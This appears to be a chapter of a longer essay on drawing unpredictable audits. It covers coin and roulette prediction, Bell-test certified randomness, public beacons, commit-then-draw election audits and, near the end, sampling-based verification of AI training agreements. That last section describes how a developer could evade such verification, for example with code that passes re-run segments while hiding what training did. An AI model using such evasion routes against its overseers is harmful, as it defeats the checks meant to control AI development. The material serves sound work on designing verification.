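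A tossed coin obeys Newton's laws, so anyone who knew exactly how it left the thumb could calculate which side would land up. Coins seem random because a tiny change in the toss can change the result. But even knowing only which side starts up gives a slight advantage. Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2023), in *Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started*, recorded 350,757 flips by 48 people. The coins landed with their starting side up 50.8% of the time. An earlier physical model had predicted about 51%, because a coin that wobbles in the air spends more time with its starting side up.

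The bias varied a lot between people and tended to shrink with practice. Many people showed almost none, but one person's coins landed on their starting side in 60.1% of 2,800 flips. Suppose an inspector uses ten flips to pick one of 1,024 sites and always starts with heads up. The inspector is then least likely to audit the site that requires ten tails. That site's chance of an audit is 15% lower than intended with the average bias, and 90% lower if the coin lands on its starting side 60.1% of the time. The inspector can avoid this by shaking the coin in closed hands first, so that nobody knows which side is up. The coins landed heads in 50.0% of all the flips.

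A roulette wheel gives an observer more time to measure. In *Predicting the outcome of roulette*, Small and Tse (2012) modelled a ball that circles the rim and slows at a steady rate until it is too slow to stay there. On a level wheel, the ball always leaves the rim at the same speed. An observer can therefore use a few early timings of the ball and the wheel to work out where the ball will drop and which numbers will be underneath.

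Small and Tse timed a roulette wheel by hand and predicted the correct half of the wheel in 13 of 22 spins. At that rate a gambler would gain 18% on average, instead of losing 2.7%, but 22 spins are too few to rule out luck. They then put a camera above the wheel for 700 spins. The ball landed in the predicted pocket significantly more often than chance would explain, although most other pockets came up about as often as expected by chance.

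A tilted roulette wheel is easier to predict, because the ball tends to leave the rim on one side. Small and Tse confirmed that a tilt of 0.2 degrees is more than enough to have this effect. In the 1960s, the mathematician Edward Thorp found a tilt like this in about a third of the Las Vegas wheels he studied. He worked with Claude Shannon, who also built the mind-reading machine described earlier.

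These forecasts come only seconds before the result, so they would help an inspectee that can change its conduct at once, but not one that needs hours to hide a violation. To forecast a throw earlier, an inspectee would have to measure the thrower's body, and small measurement errors would grow with every bounce. Nobody has shown that this is feasible. But classical physics sets no limit on how precisely an observer can measure, so the unpredictability of dice and coins depends on practical limits to what the inspectee can measure.

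### Why an ordinary quantum generator needs trust

A simple quantum generator sends single photons (particles of light) towards a half-silvered mirror. Each photon has an equal chance of passing through or being reflected, and detectors on the two paths record a 0 or a 1. Two photons can have the same description in quantum theory and still take different paths. If the theory is complete, better instruments would not help an inspectee predict the path, because there is nothing more to measure.

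However, the inspector can't tell from the output whether the generator is using this process. A manufacturer could fill a memory chip with random numbers, keep a copy and have the device read them out in order. Pironio, Acín and colleagues (2009), in *Random Numbers Certified by Bell's Theorem*, point out that nobody can rule this out for an ordinary generator from an untrusted maker. A one-terabyte chip could hold enough numbers for 11 billion selections of 200 units from 1,000.

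Heat, electrical noise and ageing parts can add patterns to the output of even an honestly made generator, and generators often fail without any obvious sign. To know how much of the output is unpredictable, the inspector needs an accurate model of the detectors, the light source and everything else inside the device. An inspector facing a more capable inspectee may not know enough to check that model.

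### The Bell test

In 1964 the physicist John Bell found a way to test whether the results of quantum measurements could have been fixed in advance. Physicists now use a version of his test to certify random numbers without trusting the devices that produce them, and they call the result device-independent randomness.

The inspector needs two devices, A and B, that cannot communicate during a run. In each run, the inspector gives each device a random setting, 0 or 1, and each device returns an output, 0 or 1. The outputs should agree unless both settings are 1, in which case they should differ.

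Suppose each device contains a fixed answer for each setting. To be right whenever at least one setting is 0, the devices need A's answer to 0 to match both of B's answers, and A's answer to 1 to match B's answer to 0. All four answers must then be the same, so the outputs also agree when both settings are 1, which is wrong. Fixed answers can therefore be right for at most three of the four pairs of settings. The devices cannot improve on this by choosing between lists of answers at random, because their average score cannot exceed the best list's score.

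The Bell score S measures how well the devices do. For each pair of settings, the inspector subtracts the share of runs with the wrong result from the share with the right one, and S is the sum of these four differences. Fixed answers give at most 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 2. Devices that measure entangled particles, which quantum theory can describe only as a pair, can be right in 85.4% of runs. This gives a score of 2√2, or about 2.83, the highest quantum theory allows.

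A score above 2 therefore limits what anyone could have known. If an inspectee could say before each run what each device would return for each setting, its predictions would form a list of fixed answers, and no such list scores above 2. Pironio and colleagues calculated how much unpredictability follows from a given score. The best guess at one device's output is right with a probability of at most ½(1 + √(2 − S²/4)), so the min-entropy per run is at least

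1 − log₂(1 + √(2 − S²/4)) bits.

| Bell score S | Runs with the right result | Best guess at an output is right at most | Minimum bits per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 100% | 0 |
| 2.2 | 77.5% | 94% | 0.08 |
| 2.5 | 81.3% | 83% | 0.27 |
| 2.7 | 83.8% | 71% | 0.49 |
| 2.83 | 85.4% | 50% | 1 |

The bound holds whatever is inside the devices, even if they remember earlier runs. It assumes that quantum theory is correct, that the devices do not interact during a run, and that the settings are independent of the devices and reach them only when the run begins. Pironio and colleagues also derived a weaker bound that does not assume quantum theory, only that the devices cannot signal to each other. The best guess is then right with probability at most 3/2 − S/4. At the highest score quantum theory allows, this is 79%, which guarantees about a third of a bit of randomness per run.

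They tested the method with two ytterbium ions in vacuum chambers about a metre apart. Entangling the ions took about eight minutes on average, so 3,016 runs took about a month. The score was 2.414. If that had been the true average, the formula would have guaranteed about 610 bits. But luck might have raised the score, so to be 99% sure of the result, the researchers had to allow for a true average as low as about 2.04. This left 42 bits, enough to choose four sites from 1,000.

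*Experimentally Generated Randomness Certified by the Impossibility of Superluminal Signals* (2018) describes a faster experiment with photons that produced 1,024 random bits. The researchers assumed only that signals cannot travel faster than light and that the settings were independent.

### A public beacon built on a Bell test

NIST and the University of Colorado have turned this method into a public randomness beacon, which Kavuri, Palfree and colleagues (2024) describe in *Traceable random numbers from a nonlocal quantum advantage*. The beacon went into service in October 2023. In its first 40 days it completed 7,434 of 7,454 attempts, and each success produced 512 random bits. Most of the failures came from software errors.

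The experiment creates pairs of entangled photons and sends them through optical fibre to two stations about 110 metres apart. While the photons are travelling, a random-number generator at each station picks a setting. The stations record their outputs within about 260 nanoseconds, but light needs about 370 nanoseconds to travel between them, so neither output can depend on the other station's setting unless something travels faster than light.

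Only about 4% of the runs contain an entangled pair. In the others, both detectors normally record nothing, which is equivalent to a fixed answer and scores 2. The average score therefore cannot be much above 2.03, and each run adds very little unpredictability. The experiment compensates by performing 250,000 runs a second. Collecting the 820 bits of min-entropy that the beacon needs takes about 11 seconds, although the system always runs for a full minute.

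The raw outputs are mostly zeros, so a computer compresses them into 512 nearly perfectly random bits. This calculation, called randomness extraction, needs a separate random seed, which comes from the drand beacon. Producing each number, including the extraction, usually takes between three and a half and five and a half minutes. Kavuri and colleagues bound the error of the whole procedure at 2^−64, less than one in 10^19.

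The laboratory at NIST, the university and drand each keep a public record of their contributions. Each new entry includes a hash of the previous one, and the records include hashes of one another. Anyone who altered an old entry would also have to change the linked records, so other participants could detect the change.

As with drand, an inspector can use the published numbers on their own only where early knowledge of the draw does no harm. Selecting 200 units from 1,000 requires 717 bits, slightly more than one number provides, so the inspector would have to join two numbers or use one as a seed.

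### Certified numbers from a quantum computer

A Bell test requires the user to keep the two devices apart, which is difficult if someone else owns them. Liu, Shaydulin and colleagues (2025), in *Certified randomness using a trapped-ion quantum processor*, tried a method that works with a single remote quantum computer. The client needs only an internet connection to the quantum computer and a great deal of ordinary computing power.

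The client sends random quantum circuits, which are sequences of operations on the computer's quantum bits. A quantum computer that runs such a circuit returns one of an enormous number of possible answers, some more likely than others. An ordinary computer can imitate this, but only slowly. If the answers arrive quickly and include enough of the more likely ones, at least some must have come from a quantum computer, whose answers nobody could have predicted.

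Quantinuum's H2-1 computer took 2.15 seconds on average to return each 56-bit answer. Frontier, the most powerful supercomputer at the time, would have needed about 100 seconds to simulate one circuit exactly. The researchers submitted 1,993 batches of circuits, and 984 came back in time and without errors, giving 30,010 answers. They used four supercomputers to score 1,522 of the answers. A perfect quantum computer would score about 1, and answers unrelated to the circuits would score about 0. The score was 0.32, just above the threshold of 0.3.

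From this, Liu and colleagues certified 71,313 bits of min-entropy and extracted 71,273 nearly perfect random bits, about one per second. They assumed a cheat that answers some circuits with a perfect quantum computer and simulates the rest on a supercomputer four times as powerful as Frontier. Such a cheat would have to use the quantum computer for at least 1,297 of the 30,010 answers (about 4%), and the certified bits come from those answers.

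The method therefore gives only computational unpredictability. The table shows how much of the output the method could certify against cheats with different amounts of computing power, for two limits on the chance of error.

| Cheat's power compared with Frontier | Certified share, error limit 1 in 100 | Certified share, error limit 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 times | 19% | 12% |
| 2 times | 16% | 9% |
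| 4 times | 11% | 4% |
| 6 times | 6% | 0 |
| 8 times | 1% | 0 |

An inspectee with six times the computing power of the Frontier supercomputer could pass the stricter test without any certified randomness in its answers. A simulation method six times as efficient as the published ones would have the same effect. Liu and colleagues expect improvements in exact simulation to cancel out, because the client can use them too. But the client can't use an improvement that the inspectee keeps secret.

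Scoring the 1,522 answers would also require the client to use all of Frontier for about 42 hours. An inspector can use the method only if it has computing power comparable to the inspectee's, which a less capable inspector lacks.

The demonstration also chose its circuits using a pseudo-random generator with a seed of only 32 random bits. After seeing the first few circuits, an inspectee could try all 4.3 billion seeds, predict the later circuits and begin simulating them early. A longer seed would easily prevent this.

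Other researchers have questioned the security analysis. *Certified randomness amplification by dynamically probing remote random quantum states* (2025) objects that the analysis allows a cheater only a narrow range of strategies, particularly in how the cheater uses the quantum computer. *Further Statistical Study of NISQ Experiments* (2025) argues that certification of this kind "cannot be trusted" if it relies on extrapolating from small circuits to large ones. This objection has less force against Liu and colleagues because they scored the actual 56-qubit circuits. But the paper also questions whether anyone can confirm that the circuits are hard to simulate, and the whole method depends on that. Liu and colleagues also say that their restricted model and many assumptions limit immediate use.

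### Randomness is needed at the start

A Bell test needs random settings, so using one to produce randomness seems to require randomness already. Pironio and colleagues explain why this requirement is unavoidable. If the inspector chose the settings by a fixed procedure, someone who knew the procedure could build devices with the right output for every run stored in them. The devices could even score 4, although their builder would know every output in advance.

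Knowing some of the settings is enough to fake a good score. If the devices contain the settings for a share f of the runs, they can be right in all of those and in three quarters of the others, which gives a score of 2 + 2f. To fake a score of 2.5, the inspectee needs to know the settings for a quarter of the runs. The average score in the NIST experiment was no higher than about 2.03, so fewer than 2% would be enough. Kavuri and colleagues allow for a small bias in the settings, of up to one part in a thousand, but not for a leak on that scale.

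The test is still useful because it can produce far more randomness than it uses, which physicists call randomness expansion. If the inspector uses one pair of settings most of the time and changes it only occasionally, choosing the settings uses few random bits. Over n runs, the number of bits needed for these choices (the seed) can grow roughly as the square root of n, while the certified output grows in proportion to n.

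The settings also need to be secret only until each run begins. If they come from a pseudo-random generator and the inspectee breaks the generator a year later, the inspectee learns the settings but still can't work out the outputs. A Bell test can therefore use settings that are unpredictable for only a few minutes to produce outputs that later advances in computing won't make predictable.

Another method, called randomness amplification, starts from a source whose bits are all slightly predictable. Suppose an inspectee that knows all the earlier bits, and anything else relevant, can predict the next bit with probability at most ½ + ε. Miklos Santha and Umesh Vazirani proved in the 1980s that no classical calculation can turn one such source into nearly perfect bits. In 2012, Roger Colbeck and Renato Renner showed that quantum devices can. According to *Quantum Random Number Generators*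 (2026), a review of the field, their method works if ε is below 0.058.

The method requires that the inspectee can predict each bit at most 55.8% of the time. If the inspectee knew only which side started up, the average coin flip, at 50.8%, would meet this limit, but flips by the person with a 60.1% bias would not. If the inspectee could film a toss and calculate the result, it would exceed the limit no matter who tossed the coin. Later protocols can in theory use much more predictable sources, as long as the inspectee cannot predict them completely.

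*Randomness from causally independent processes* (2025) explains that amplification uses Bell tests that remain conclusive even when the settings are not perfectly random. The inspector feeds the weak source into such a test and processes the outputs. *Device-Independent Randomness Amplification* (2024) reports an experiment that did this with superconducting circuits. It required both a high Bell score and a large amount of data, a combination no earlier experiment had achieved. The 2026 review dates the first experimental realisation to 2026, presumably because this work was formally published that year.

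Even amplification needs some independence between the source and the devices. An inspectee that built both could make the settings follow a list stored in the devices. *Self-testing with untrusted random number generators* (2026) relaxes the assumption of full independence but still requires a condition on the source. The inspector should therefore generate the settings itself, for example with dice, or combine several sources.

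### Sealed rooms and the computers outside the test

The Bell test works even with badly made or malicious devices, but only if they cannot exchange information during a run. To ensure this, the inspector can place them so far apart that light cannot travel between them in time, as NIST does, or shield them from each other.

Even a less capable inspector can check distance with simple tools. The NIST team measured the distances between its stations with a tape measure and allowed an uncertainty of about a metre. The inspectee could in principle have supplied the photon source, the optics and the detectors. But the clocks that time the outputs must be accurate, and the generators that pick the settings must not reveal them early. If the inspectee tampered with the clocks, late outputs could appear to be on time.

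Shielding relies more on technology. Of the known forces, gravity is extremely weak, the nuclear forces have very short ranges, and conductors can block electromagnetic signals. But a shielded box needs openings for its settings and outputs. Pironio and colleagues warn that inspectors must take particular care if an adversary supplied the device, because it might contain a hidden transmitter.

A Bell test can still work when a little information leaks between the devices, if the inspector accounts for the leak. *Quantum Nonlocality and Device-Independent Randomness are Robust to Noisy Signaling Channels* (2026) studies Bell tests with some noisy communication between the devices, as when both are on one chip. If the inspector wrongly assumes there is no communication, the certificate of randomness may be false.

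The sealed room must also keep the numbers secret after the devices produce them. Distance does not help, because a signal that leaves the building will eventually reach the inspectee. Pironio and colleagues note that cryptography would be impossible if nobody could stop information from leaving a room. The inspector has to rely on walls, locks and staff, as it would for a handwritten list.

Reusing devices creates another risk. In 2013, Jonathan Barrett, Colbeck and Adrian Kent described devices that store the numbers they produce for one task and later reveal them through test results that the user publishes. An inspector who draws a year's schedule in January and publishes the details of another test in February might give away the schedule. The safest response is to prevent used devices from ever communicating with the outside, which is expensive if the inspector cannot reuse them.

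The certificate also covers only the raw outputs. Ordinary computers calculate the score, extract the final bits and turn them into a list of sites, and tampering with any of these computers can replace a perfectly random number with one that the inspectee chose. This is why the Colorado beacon publishes its plan before each Bell test and hashes of its data before drand releases its next number. Anyone can then use the published data to check the calculation.

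The extraction step makes the beacon depend partly on computational assumptions again. It needs about 250,000 seed bits, which the beacon produces by stretching a 512-bit drand number with a hash function. The proof requires a truly random seed, so it applies only if the stretched seed is a good enough substitute. An inspectee who could calculate drand's numbers in advance might also have tampered devices produce data tailored to those numbers, although the Bell test would limit how much control the devices had. An inspector who wanted unconditional unpredictability would need to supply the full seed from an independent physical source.

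### Could a better theory predict the results?

Quantum theory gives only probabilities for most measurements, but that doesn't rule out a better theory that predicts more. A much more capable inspectee might discover such a theory and keep it secret. In 2011, Colbeck and Renner argued that no extension of quantum theory can improve its predictions, as long as experimenters can choose their measurement settings freely.

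Their argument uses a Bell test with many settings. The test uses pairs of entangled photons that always give the same result, "pass" or "blocked", when they meet polarising filters at the same angle. If the filters differ by 0.45 degrees, the results disagree only about once in 16,000 runs. But turning a filter by 90 degrees reverses the result, so a photon that would have passed is blocked.

Now suppose extra information tells an inspectee that the first photon will pass with probability q. If the photons cannot signal to each other, turning one filter cannot change the probability for the other photon. The probabilities for the two photons can then differ, on average, by no more than the rate at which their results disagree. If the filters are turned alternately in 200 steps of 0.45 degrees, each step can change the probability of "pass" by at most about 1/16,000, and all 200 steps by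 at most about 0.012. These steps cover 90 degrees, so the probability must change from q to 1 − q. Since q and 1 − q can differ by at most 0.012, q is at most about 50.6%. With more and smaller steps, the limit approaches 50%.

In a real experiment, imperfect photons and detectors add disagreements, so the measured limit never reaches 50%. The argument also shows that in any theory that rejects its conclusion, either hidden influences must pass between the photons or the settings must be correlated with the information that predicts the results. Two well-known approaches to quantum physics each take one of these options.

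In Bohmian mechanics, which David Bohm proposed in 1952, particles always have definite positions, and a wave guides their motion. Someone who knew the wave and the exact positions could calculate every result in advance. A measurement on one entangled particle instantly affects the motion of the other, however far away it is, which is how the theory can produce Bell scores above 2.

Bohmian mechanics normally makes the same predictions as quantum theory, because particles' positions are distributed exactly as quantum probabilities require. In that state, called quantum equilibrium, nobody can learn the positions well enough to make better predictions than quantum theory's or to send signals faster than light. A Bohmian would therefore say that the inspector's number was already determined but that the inspectee had no way to learn it. Some physicists, notably Antony Valentini, have suggested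 that matter out of equilibrium may have existed in the early universe, though no experiment has found any. An inspectee that found or created such matter might predict quantum results, and could also signal faster than light.

Superdeterminism denies that the settings are independent of the particles. It holds that a shared past correlates them, so the devices can contain fixed answers and still score above 2. Physicists who take the idea seriously include Gerard 't Hooft, Tim Palmer and Sabine Hossenfelder.

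A Bell test reported in 2018 took its settings from the light of two quasars, the bright centres of distant galaxies. The light had been travelling for at least 7.8 billion years, and the score was still above 2. A hidden link between the settings and the photons would therefore have to go back at least that far. A superdeterminist can accept this because everything in the universe has a shared past, so no Bell test can completely refute superdeterminism.

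Critics object that superdeterminism would undermine experiments in general, because any random choice of what to test could be part of a hidden pattern. Its defenders reply that the pattern need only matter for quantum measurements. Even if an inspector's random numbers are determined, they may still be unpredictable. To exploit superdeterminism, an inspectee would need a working theory of the hidden links and access to the information they depend on. Nobody has published a superdeterministic theory that predicts individual results better than quantum theory does.

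*Certifying closed labs in device-independent tests of indefinite causality* (2026) notes that even the most careful Bell tests rest on some auxiliary assumptions about the devices or about physical theory. The inspector cannot rule out that a more capable inspectee knows better physics. But to predict the inspector's choices, such an inspectee would have to exploit, in practice, a failure of either the ban on faster-than-light signals or the independence of the settings, which would take much more than a faster computer or a clever algorithm.

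### What the certificate guarantees

If its assumptions hold, a Bell test guarantees that nobody could have known the number before the devices generated it, whatever their intelligence or computing power. This includes the manufacturer, the inspector and the inspectee. The inspectee could not have stolen the number beforehand, because no copy existed, or calculated it from earlier information. The guarantee allows for a stated chance of error and applies to the whole number after extraction.

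This protection ends once the measurement is made, after which a number from a Bell test can be copied or leaked as easily as any other number.

The certificate also does not cover what the inspector does with the number, such as rejecting a draw or applying it to an altered list. A Bell test therefore adds little to everyday security for an inspector with trustworthy dice and a private room. It is most useful when the inspector needs many random bits and must rely on equipment that the inspectee may have designed.

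## Drawing the audit after the conduct is fixed

A random number can leak once it exists, however good its source. But the leak does no harm if the inspectee can no longer change the conduct that the number selects. The inspector can ensure this by drawing the audit only after the inspectee has committed to a record of its conduct.

### Commit, draw, open, check

Suppose an inspectee keeps 1,024 files, one for each piece of work, and the inspector wants to audit 200 of them:

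1. The inspectee hashes every file, then hashes the results in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, and so on until one hash remains. It sends this last hash to the inspector as its commitment.
2. The inspector generates a fresh random number, which selects 200 files.
3. The inspectee hands over those files. With each one it sends the ten other hashes that the inspector needs to recalculate the final hash.
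4. The inspector confirms that the files match the commitment, then compares them with independent evidence of what happened.

The computer scientist Ralph Merkle devised this arrangement of hashes, called a Merkle tree, in the 1970s. The commitment is 32 bytes and the ten hashes total 320 bytes, so the inspector doesn't have to collect the other 824 files. As in the coin toss by telephone, each file needs some random padding. Sealed boxes or envelopes can serve the same purpose for physical evidence.

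The draw in the second step can be public because the inspectee can no longer change its files by then. To cheat, the inspectee must foresee the draw when it commits, influence the draw, or falsify the evidence that the inspector uses in the fourth step.

That last step matters because a commitment shows that a file has not changed, but not that its contents were true. A warehouse can commit to a false inventory, and the inspector will find out only by counting the goods.

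### Election audits

Many US states audit elections in this order. The record is the voting machines' count, and the independent evidence is the paper ballots. The inspectee is anyone who might have altered the count, such as a hacker or a dishonest official. Calandrino and colleagues insist that officials create the seed only after all results are final. Otherwise, a cheat could wait for the selection and then report false totals only where the audit wouldn't check.

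*Preserving Anonymity of Cast Vote Records* (Lindeman, McCarthy and colleagues, 2017) adds that officials should first publish a hash of the data under audit and later release the data, so that anyone can check that they did not change it after the draw. If releasing an unusual ballot would reveal how a particular person voted, the paper suggests leaving it out of the release and counting it in the way that least supports the reported winner. Similarly, an inspector could treat any file that the inspectee fails to produce as if it contained a violation.

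The Colorado Secretary of State's *Rule 25. Post-election audit* (2024) requires each county that audits individual ballots to upload two hashed files by the tenth day after the election, one listing where every ballot is stored and the other recording how the machines read each one. On the thirteenth day, randomly chosen attendees at a public meeting take turns rolling a ten-sided die to produce a seed of at least 20 digits. Members of different parties then fetch the selected ballots, check the seals on the containers and compare the paper with the machines' reading.

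To foresee this draw, a cheat would have to predict on the tenth day who would attend a meeting three days later, who would be chosen to roll, and how the die would bounce. The roulette forecasts described earlier were made only seconds before the result.

Influencing the draw may be easier, because each roll contributes only one digit. If a cheat could fix 19 of the 20 digits in advance, only ten seeds would be possible. If each seed selected 200 of 1,000 units, about 107 units would appear in none of the ten samples, and the audit would miss a violation at any of them. Five fair rolls would almost remove this risk, and in the envelope procedure one honest participant is enough.

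### How many ballots, and how many forgeries

Texas held its first statewide audit of this kind in November 2026. It covered a Senate race that James Talarico won by about 1.19 million votes, according to *Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep* (Radcliffe, 2026). *Texas Secretary of State launches first-of-its-kind audit of U.S. Senate election* (Houston Public Media, 2026) reports that voters cast about 10 million ballots and that officials broadcast the dice rolls live.

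These are called risk-limiting audits because they limit the risk of confirming a wrong result. In Colorado, that limit is at most 5% for statewide races when auditors compare individual ballots with the machines' readings.

The number of ballots to check depends on the margin of victory. Moving one vote from the loser to the winner changes the margin by two, so if the Texas machines had reported the wrong winner, they would have had to misread at least 595,000 ballots. The table shows how many randomly chosen ballots auditors would need to compare with the machines' readings to have a 95% chance of finding at least one misread ballot. It assumes 10 million ballots and ignores accidental errors, which real audits have to allow for.

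| Reported margin | Misread ballots if the result is wrong | Ballots to check | Misread ballots in the sample, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,190,000 | at least 595,000 | 49 | 2.9 |
| 200,000 | at least 100,000 | 299 | 3.0 |
| 50,000 | at least 25,000 | 1,197 | 3.0 |

The last column shows why the paper needs protection after the draw. A cheat who wanted the paper to match the false Texas count would have to replace 595,000 ballots before the draw, but only about three after it. Hashes protect only the electronic files, so for the paper Colorado relies on sealed containers and an unbroken record of who has had custody of them.

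Counting soon after the draw also helps. When Georgia audited its primary elections in May 2026, twenty people each rolled a die in public on a Thursday. Some counties began counting that day, and most of the others were due to start the next day, according to the Georgia Recorder (2026).

The date of the audit does not have to be secret. Fulton County's *Notice of Risk Limiting Audit (RLA)* (2026) announced in August, more than ten weeks before the November election, that the audit count would begin on 13 November. Unlike a nursing home that can prepare for an inspection, a cheat gains nothing from knowing the date, because the auditors examine votes that the machines have already counted.

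Everyone still has to prepare, since nobody knows in advance who will be selected. In Pennsylvania's 2022 audit, officials catalogued numbered batches of ballots from every county before entering the seed, according to Votebeat's *Inside the post-election review designed to give Pa. voters more confidence* (2022). The seed selected 25 batches, containing 10,209 ballots, from seven of the 67 counties. Chester County had recruited six teams of three auditors, but none of its batches were selected. In November 2026, ten state employees rolled dice for the state's latest audit, according to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Department of State Begins Risk-Limiting Audit of 2026 General Election* (2026).

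Georgia also uses a hash to keep hand counters from knowing the machines' total for each batch in advance, since they might, even unconsciously, adjust their count to match it. The Georgia Secretary of State's *Audit Information* explains that officials published only a hash of the totals before the count, because the totals themselves might have given auditors a "number to hit". They released the totals afterwards, so anyone could check them against the hash.

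For this purpose, the hash has to be published before the counting, but to protect the draw, it has to be published before the dice roll. Georgia's Secretary of State, Brad Raffensperger, tweeted the hash at 11:52 on the morning of the dice roll in May 2026, according to his office's *Raffensperger Announces Primary Risk Limiting Audit Confirms Accurate Vote Count* (2026). The announcement does not give the time of the roll, so it does not establish that the hash came first.

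### Cut-and-choose

Cryptographers use the same order when one party must show that it prepared something honestly without revealing all of it. They call this cut-and-choose, after the rule that one child cuts the cake and the other chooses a piece.

Electronic money based on David Chaum's blind signatures provides an example. A customer wants a bank to sign a $10 note without seeing its serial number, so that the bank can't trace how the customer spends it. The customer prepares 100 notes and seals each one cryptographically. The bank picks 99 at random, has the customer open them and checks that each is for $10. It then signs the last one unseen. A customer who makes one note worth $1,000 succeeds only if the bank leaves that note sealed, a 1% chance. The extra gain would be $990, so any fine above $10 makes the attempt unprofitable on average.

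Some protocols for calculating with secret data make the chance that cheating succeeds much smaller still. One party prepares 40 encrypted copies of the same program, and the other then tosses a coin for each copy to decide whether to open it. One correct copy among the unopened ones is enough to give the right result. To succeed, a cheat must therefore make every opened copy correct and every unopened copy incorrect. That requires guessing all 40 coin tosses, which has a chance of about one in a trillion.

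Most inspectors cannot get such low odds with a small sample, because an honest file does not cancel out a violation in another file. If exactly one of 1,024 files contains a violation, an inspector who audits half of them at random will miss it half the time.

### Selections computed from the record

Instead of rolling dice, an inspector could calculate the selection from the record itself, for example by using the inspectee's commitment as the seed. The inspectee cannot know the selection until it has finished the record, and anyone can repeat the calculation. For elections, Calandrino and colleagues suggest that a complicated function of the electronic records could choose the ballots, making it infeasible to change enough records to alter the result without detection.

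The weakness is that the inspectee can calculate the selection before submitting the record. If it does not like the result, it can get new draws by changing harmless details in the record, such as a space or a rounding, and calculating again.

Trying many versions of the record can defeat even very heavy auditing. Suppose 10 of 1,000 files contain violations and the inspector audits 900. A random selection misses all ten about once in 15 billion draws. Thirty-four harmless details, each with two possible forms, give 17 billion versions of the record. The 20 kilowatts of hashing chips described earlier could probably find a version that makes the audit miss all ten files in less than a second.

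More auditing solves the problem only if a violation must affect many units. In the Texas example, checking 49 ballots leaves a 5% chance of missing the fraud, so a cheat would need about 20 attempts on average. Checking about 1,450 ballots would reduce that chance to one in 2^128, too low for any realistic number of attempts to be enough. If the margin were only 50,000 votes, reducing the chance that far would require checking about 35,400 ballots.

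Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir used the same idea in 1986 for cryptographic proofs in which one party answers random challenges from another. They replaced the random challenges with ones computed by hashing the first party's commitments. This is safe only if there are enough challenges to make it practically impossible for a cheating party to find commitments that produce a set it can answer. Reaching that level of certainty would take more audits than an inspector needs to deter violations.

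The inspector can solve this much more easily by waiting for the commitment and then making the selection with new dice rolls or the next number from a randomness beacon. The inspectee can still prepare billions of versions of its record, but it can't tell before committing which one will escape detection, so it has only one attempt.

The rules must also stop the inspectee from committing to several versions and later claiming that the one with the most favorable draw was the real record, since each extra version gives it another draw to choose from. The inspector should accept one commitment for each period, record when it arrived, and treat any correction after the draw as grounds for auditing everything. An inspectee that can foresee the outside number can again test versions in private before committing, so the source of that number still has to meet the standards in the last two sections.

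### Sampling the training of AI systems

Researchers have proposed similar audits for agreements on AI. Countries might agree, for example, not to train certain dangerous systems. But from outside the data centre, forbidden training looks much like permitted training, because both use thousands of the same specialised chips for weeks or months.

Training an AI model means repeatedly adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) made an early proposal in which software built into each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in the chip's memory. The developer would keep a transcript of each training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the weights.

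Inspectors would later examine a random sample of chips. The developer would have to supply the matching transcript for the hash of each snapshot the inspectors found. The two sides would then check, without exposing the developer's secrets, that retraining according to the transcript would produce that snapshot. As long as the developer can't tamper with the chip, the snapshot acts as a commitment that the developer did not write.

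Shavit assumes that the developer is what cryptographers call a covert adversary, one that will break the rules only if it can still appear compliant. Random audits rely on a similar assumption, although an inspectee in the inspection game will accept some risk of discovery if the gain is large enough.

Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips and uses 1,000 of them for forbidden training. If the log of each of those chips reveals the violation, inspecting about 300 random chips gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. If a log captures the forbidden training only half the time, inspectors need to inspect about 600 for the same chance.

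Inspectors could also sample segments of a training run, by starting from one saved version of the weights and repeating the steps that should lead to the next. If a run has 100,000 segments and 1% of them break the rules, repeating 300 at random would be as effective as inspecting 300 chips, and would take only 0.3% of the original computing. But if only one segment broke the rules, inspectors would miss it 99.7% of the time. Sampling is therefore better suited to rules about the bulk of the training than to rules that a few steps could break.

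*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes in more detail how to do this between rival states. Data centres would keep registers of what their chips do, and inspectors would confirm an entry by repeating the work in a data centre that both sides trust. Ideally, that data centre would report only whether the entry was correct. The main drawback is that the process needs access to the developer's code, even if only inside a secure system. According to the paper, such information might one day be as sensitive as the location of nuclear weapons.

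*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives inspectors two tasks. They must check that declared uses of chips follow the rules and that there are no undeclared uses. Repeating declared work helps with the first task but cannot reveal a training run that the developer left off the list. The paper therefore suggests adding sensors, such as power meters, to estimate how much computing a data centre has done. If the declared work accounts for only 90% of the estimate, the developer has to explain the rest.

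Even then, a developer might have another data centre that nobody knows about. Shavit proposed to track chips from the factory, but hundreds of thousands were already in use by 2023, many without the necessary security features. Baker and colleagues would supplement technical checks with whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence.

They also list an unsolved problem that is especially important with a more capable inspectee. A developer might design code and data that pass when inspectors repeat part of the work but conceal what the training really did. Better random numbers would not help, because every segment the inspectors drew might pass. Repeating a calculation on AI chips also does not always give exactly the same result, so inspectors have to accept small differences, and a developer could hide small changes among them.

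Baker and colleagues think states could eventually build six largely independent layers of verification, each able to provide meaningful evidence by itself. But they expect that cheats could get around the layers that use chips and sensors until there is much more research and testing. Their working paper had not been formally peer reviewed. It also assumes that the cheats would be determined states. An inspectee more capable than any state might find methods that Baker and colleagues did not consider.

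### When the record is missing or false

Drawing the audit later works only if the conduct leaves a complete record. If no air pollution monitor ran on a given day, there is no filter from that day to analyse, and a ballot missing from the list cannot be drawn. Colorado therefore requires each county to keep its list of ballots independently of the voting system and to check that the number of ballots on the list equals the number of machine readings.

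The record also has to be accurate from the start. Georgia's touch-screen machines print a paper ballot with the voter's choices in words and in a QR code, according to CBS News' *Secretary of State finds few discrepancies in Georgia midterm election ballot audit* (2026). Scanners count the codes and hand counters read the words, so the audit can find a mismatch between the two. But if a hacked machine printed the wrong choice in both, the audit would confirm a false result unless voters noticed the error on their own ballots.

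The journalist Mark Niesse reports that critics of the machines say the state's audit might not detect manipulated ballots. Election officials replied that paper ballots can be used to check the computers, and that there was no evidence that anyone had ever tampered with the equipment during an election. Both sides may be right, because a lack of evidence is reassuring only if the available checks would have revealed tampering.

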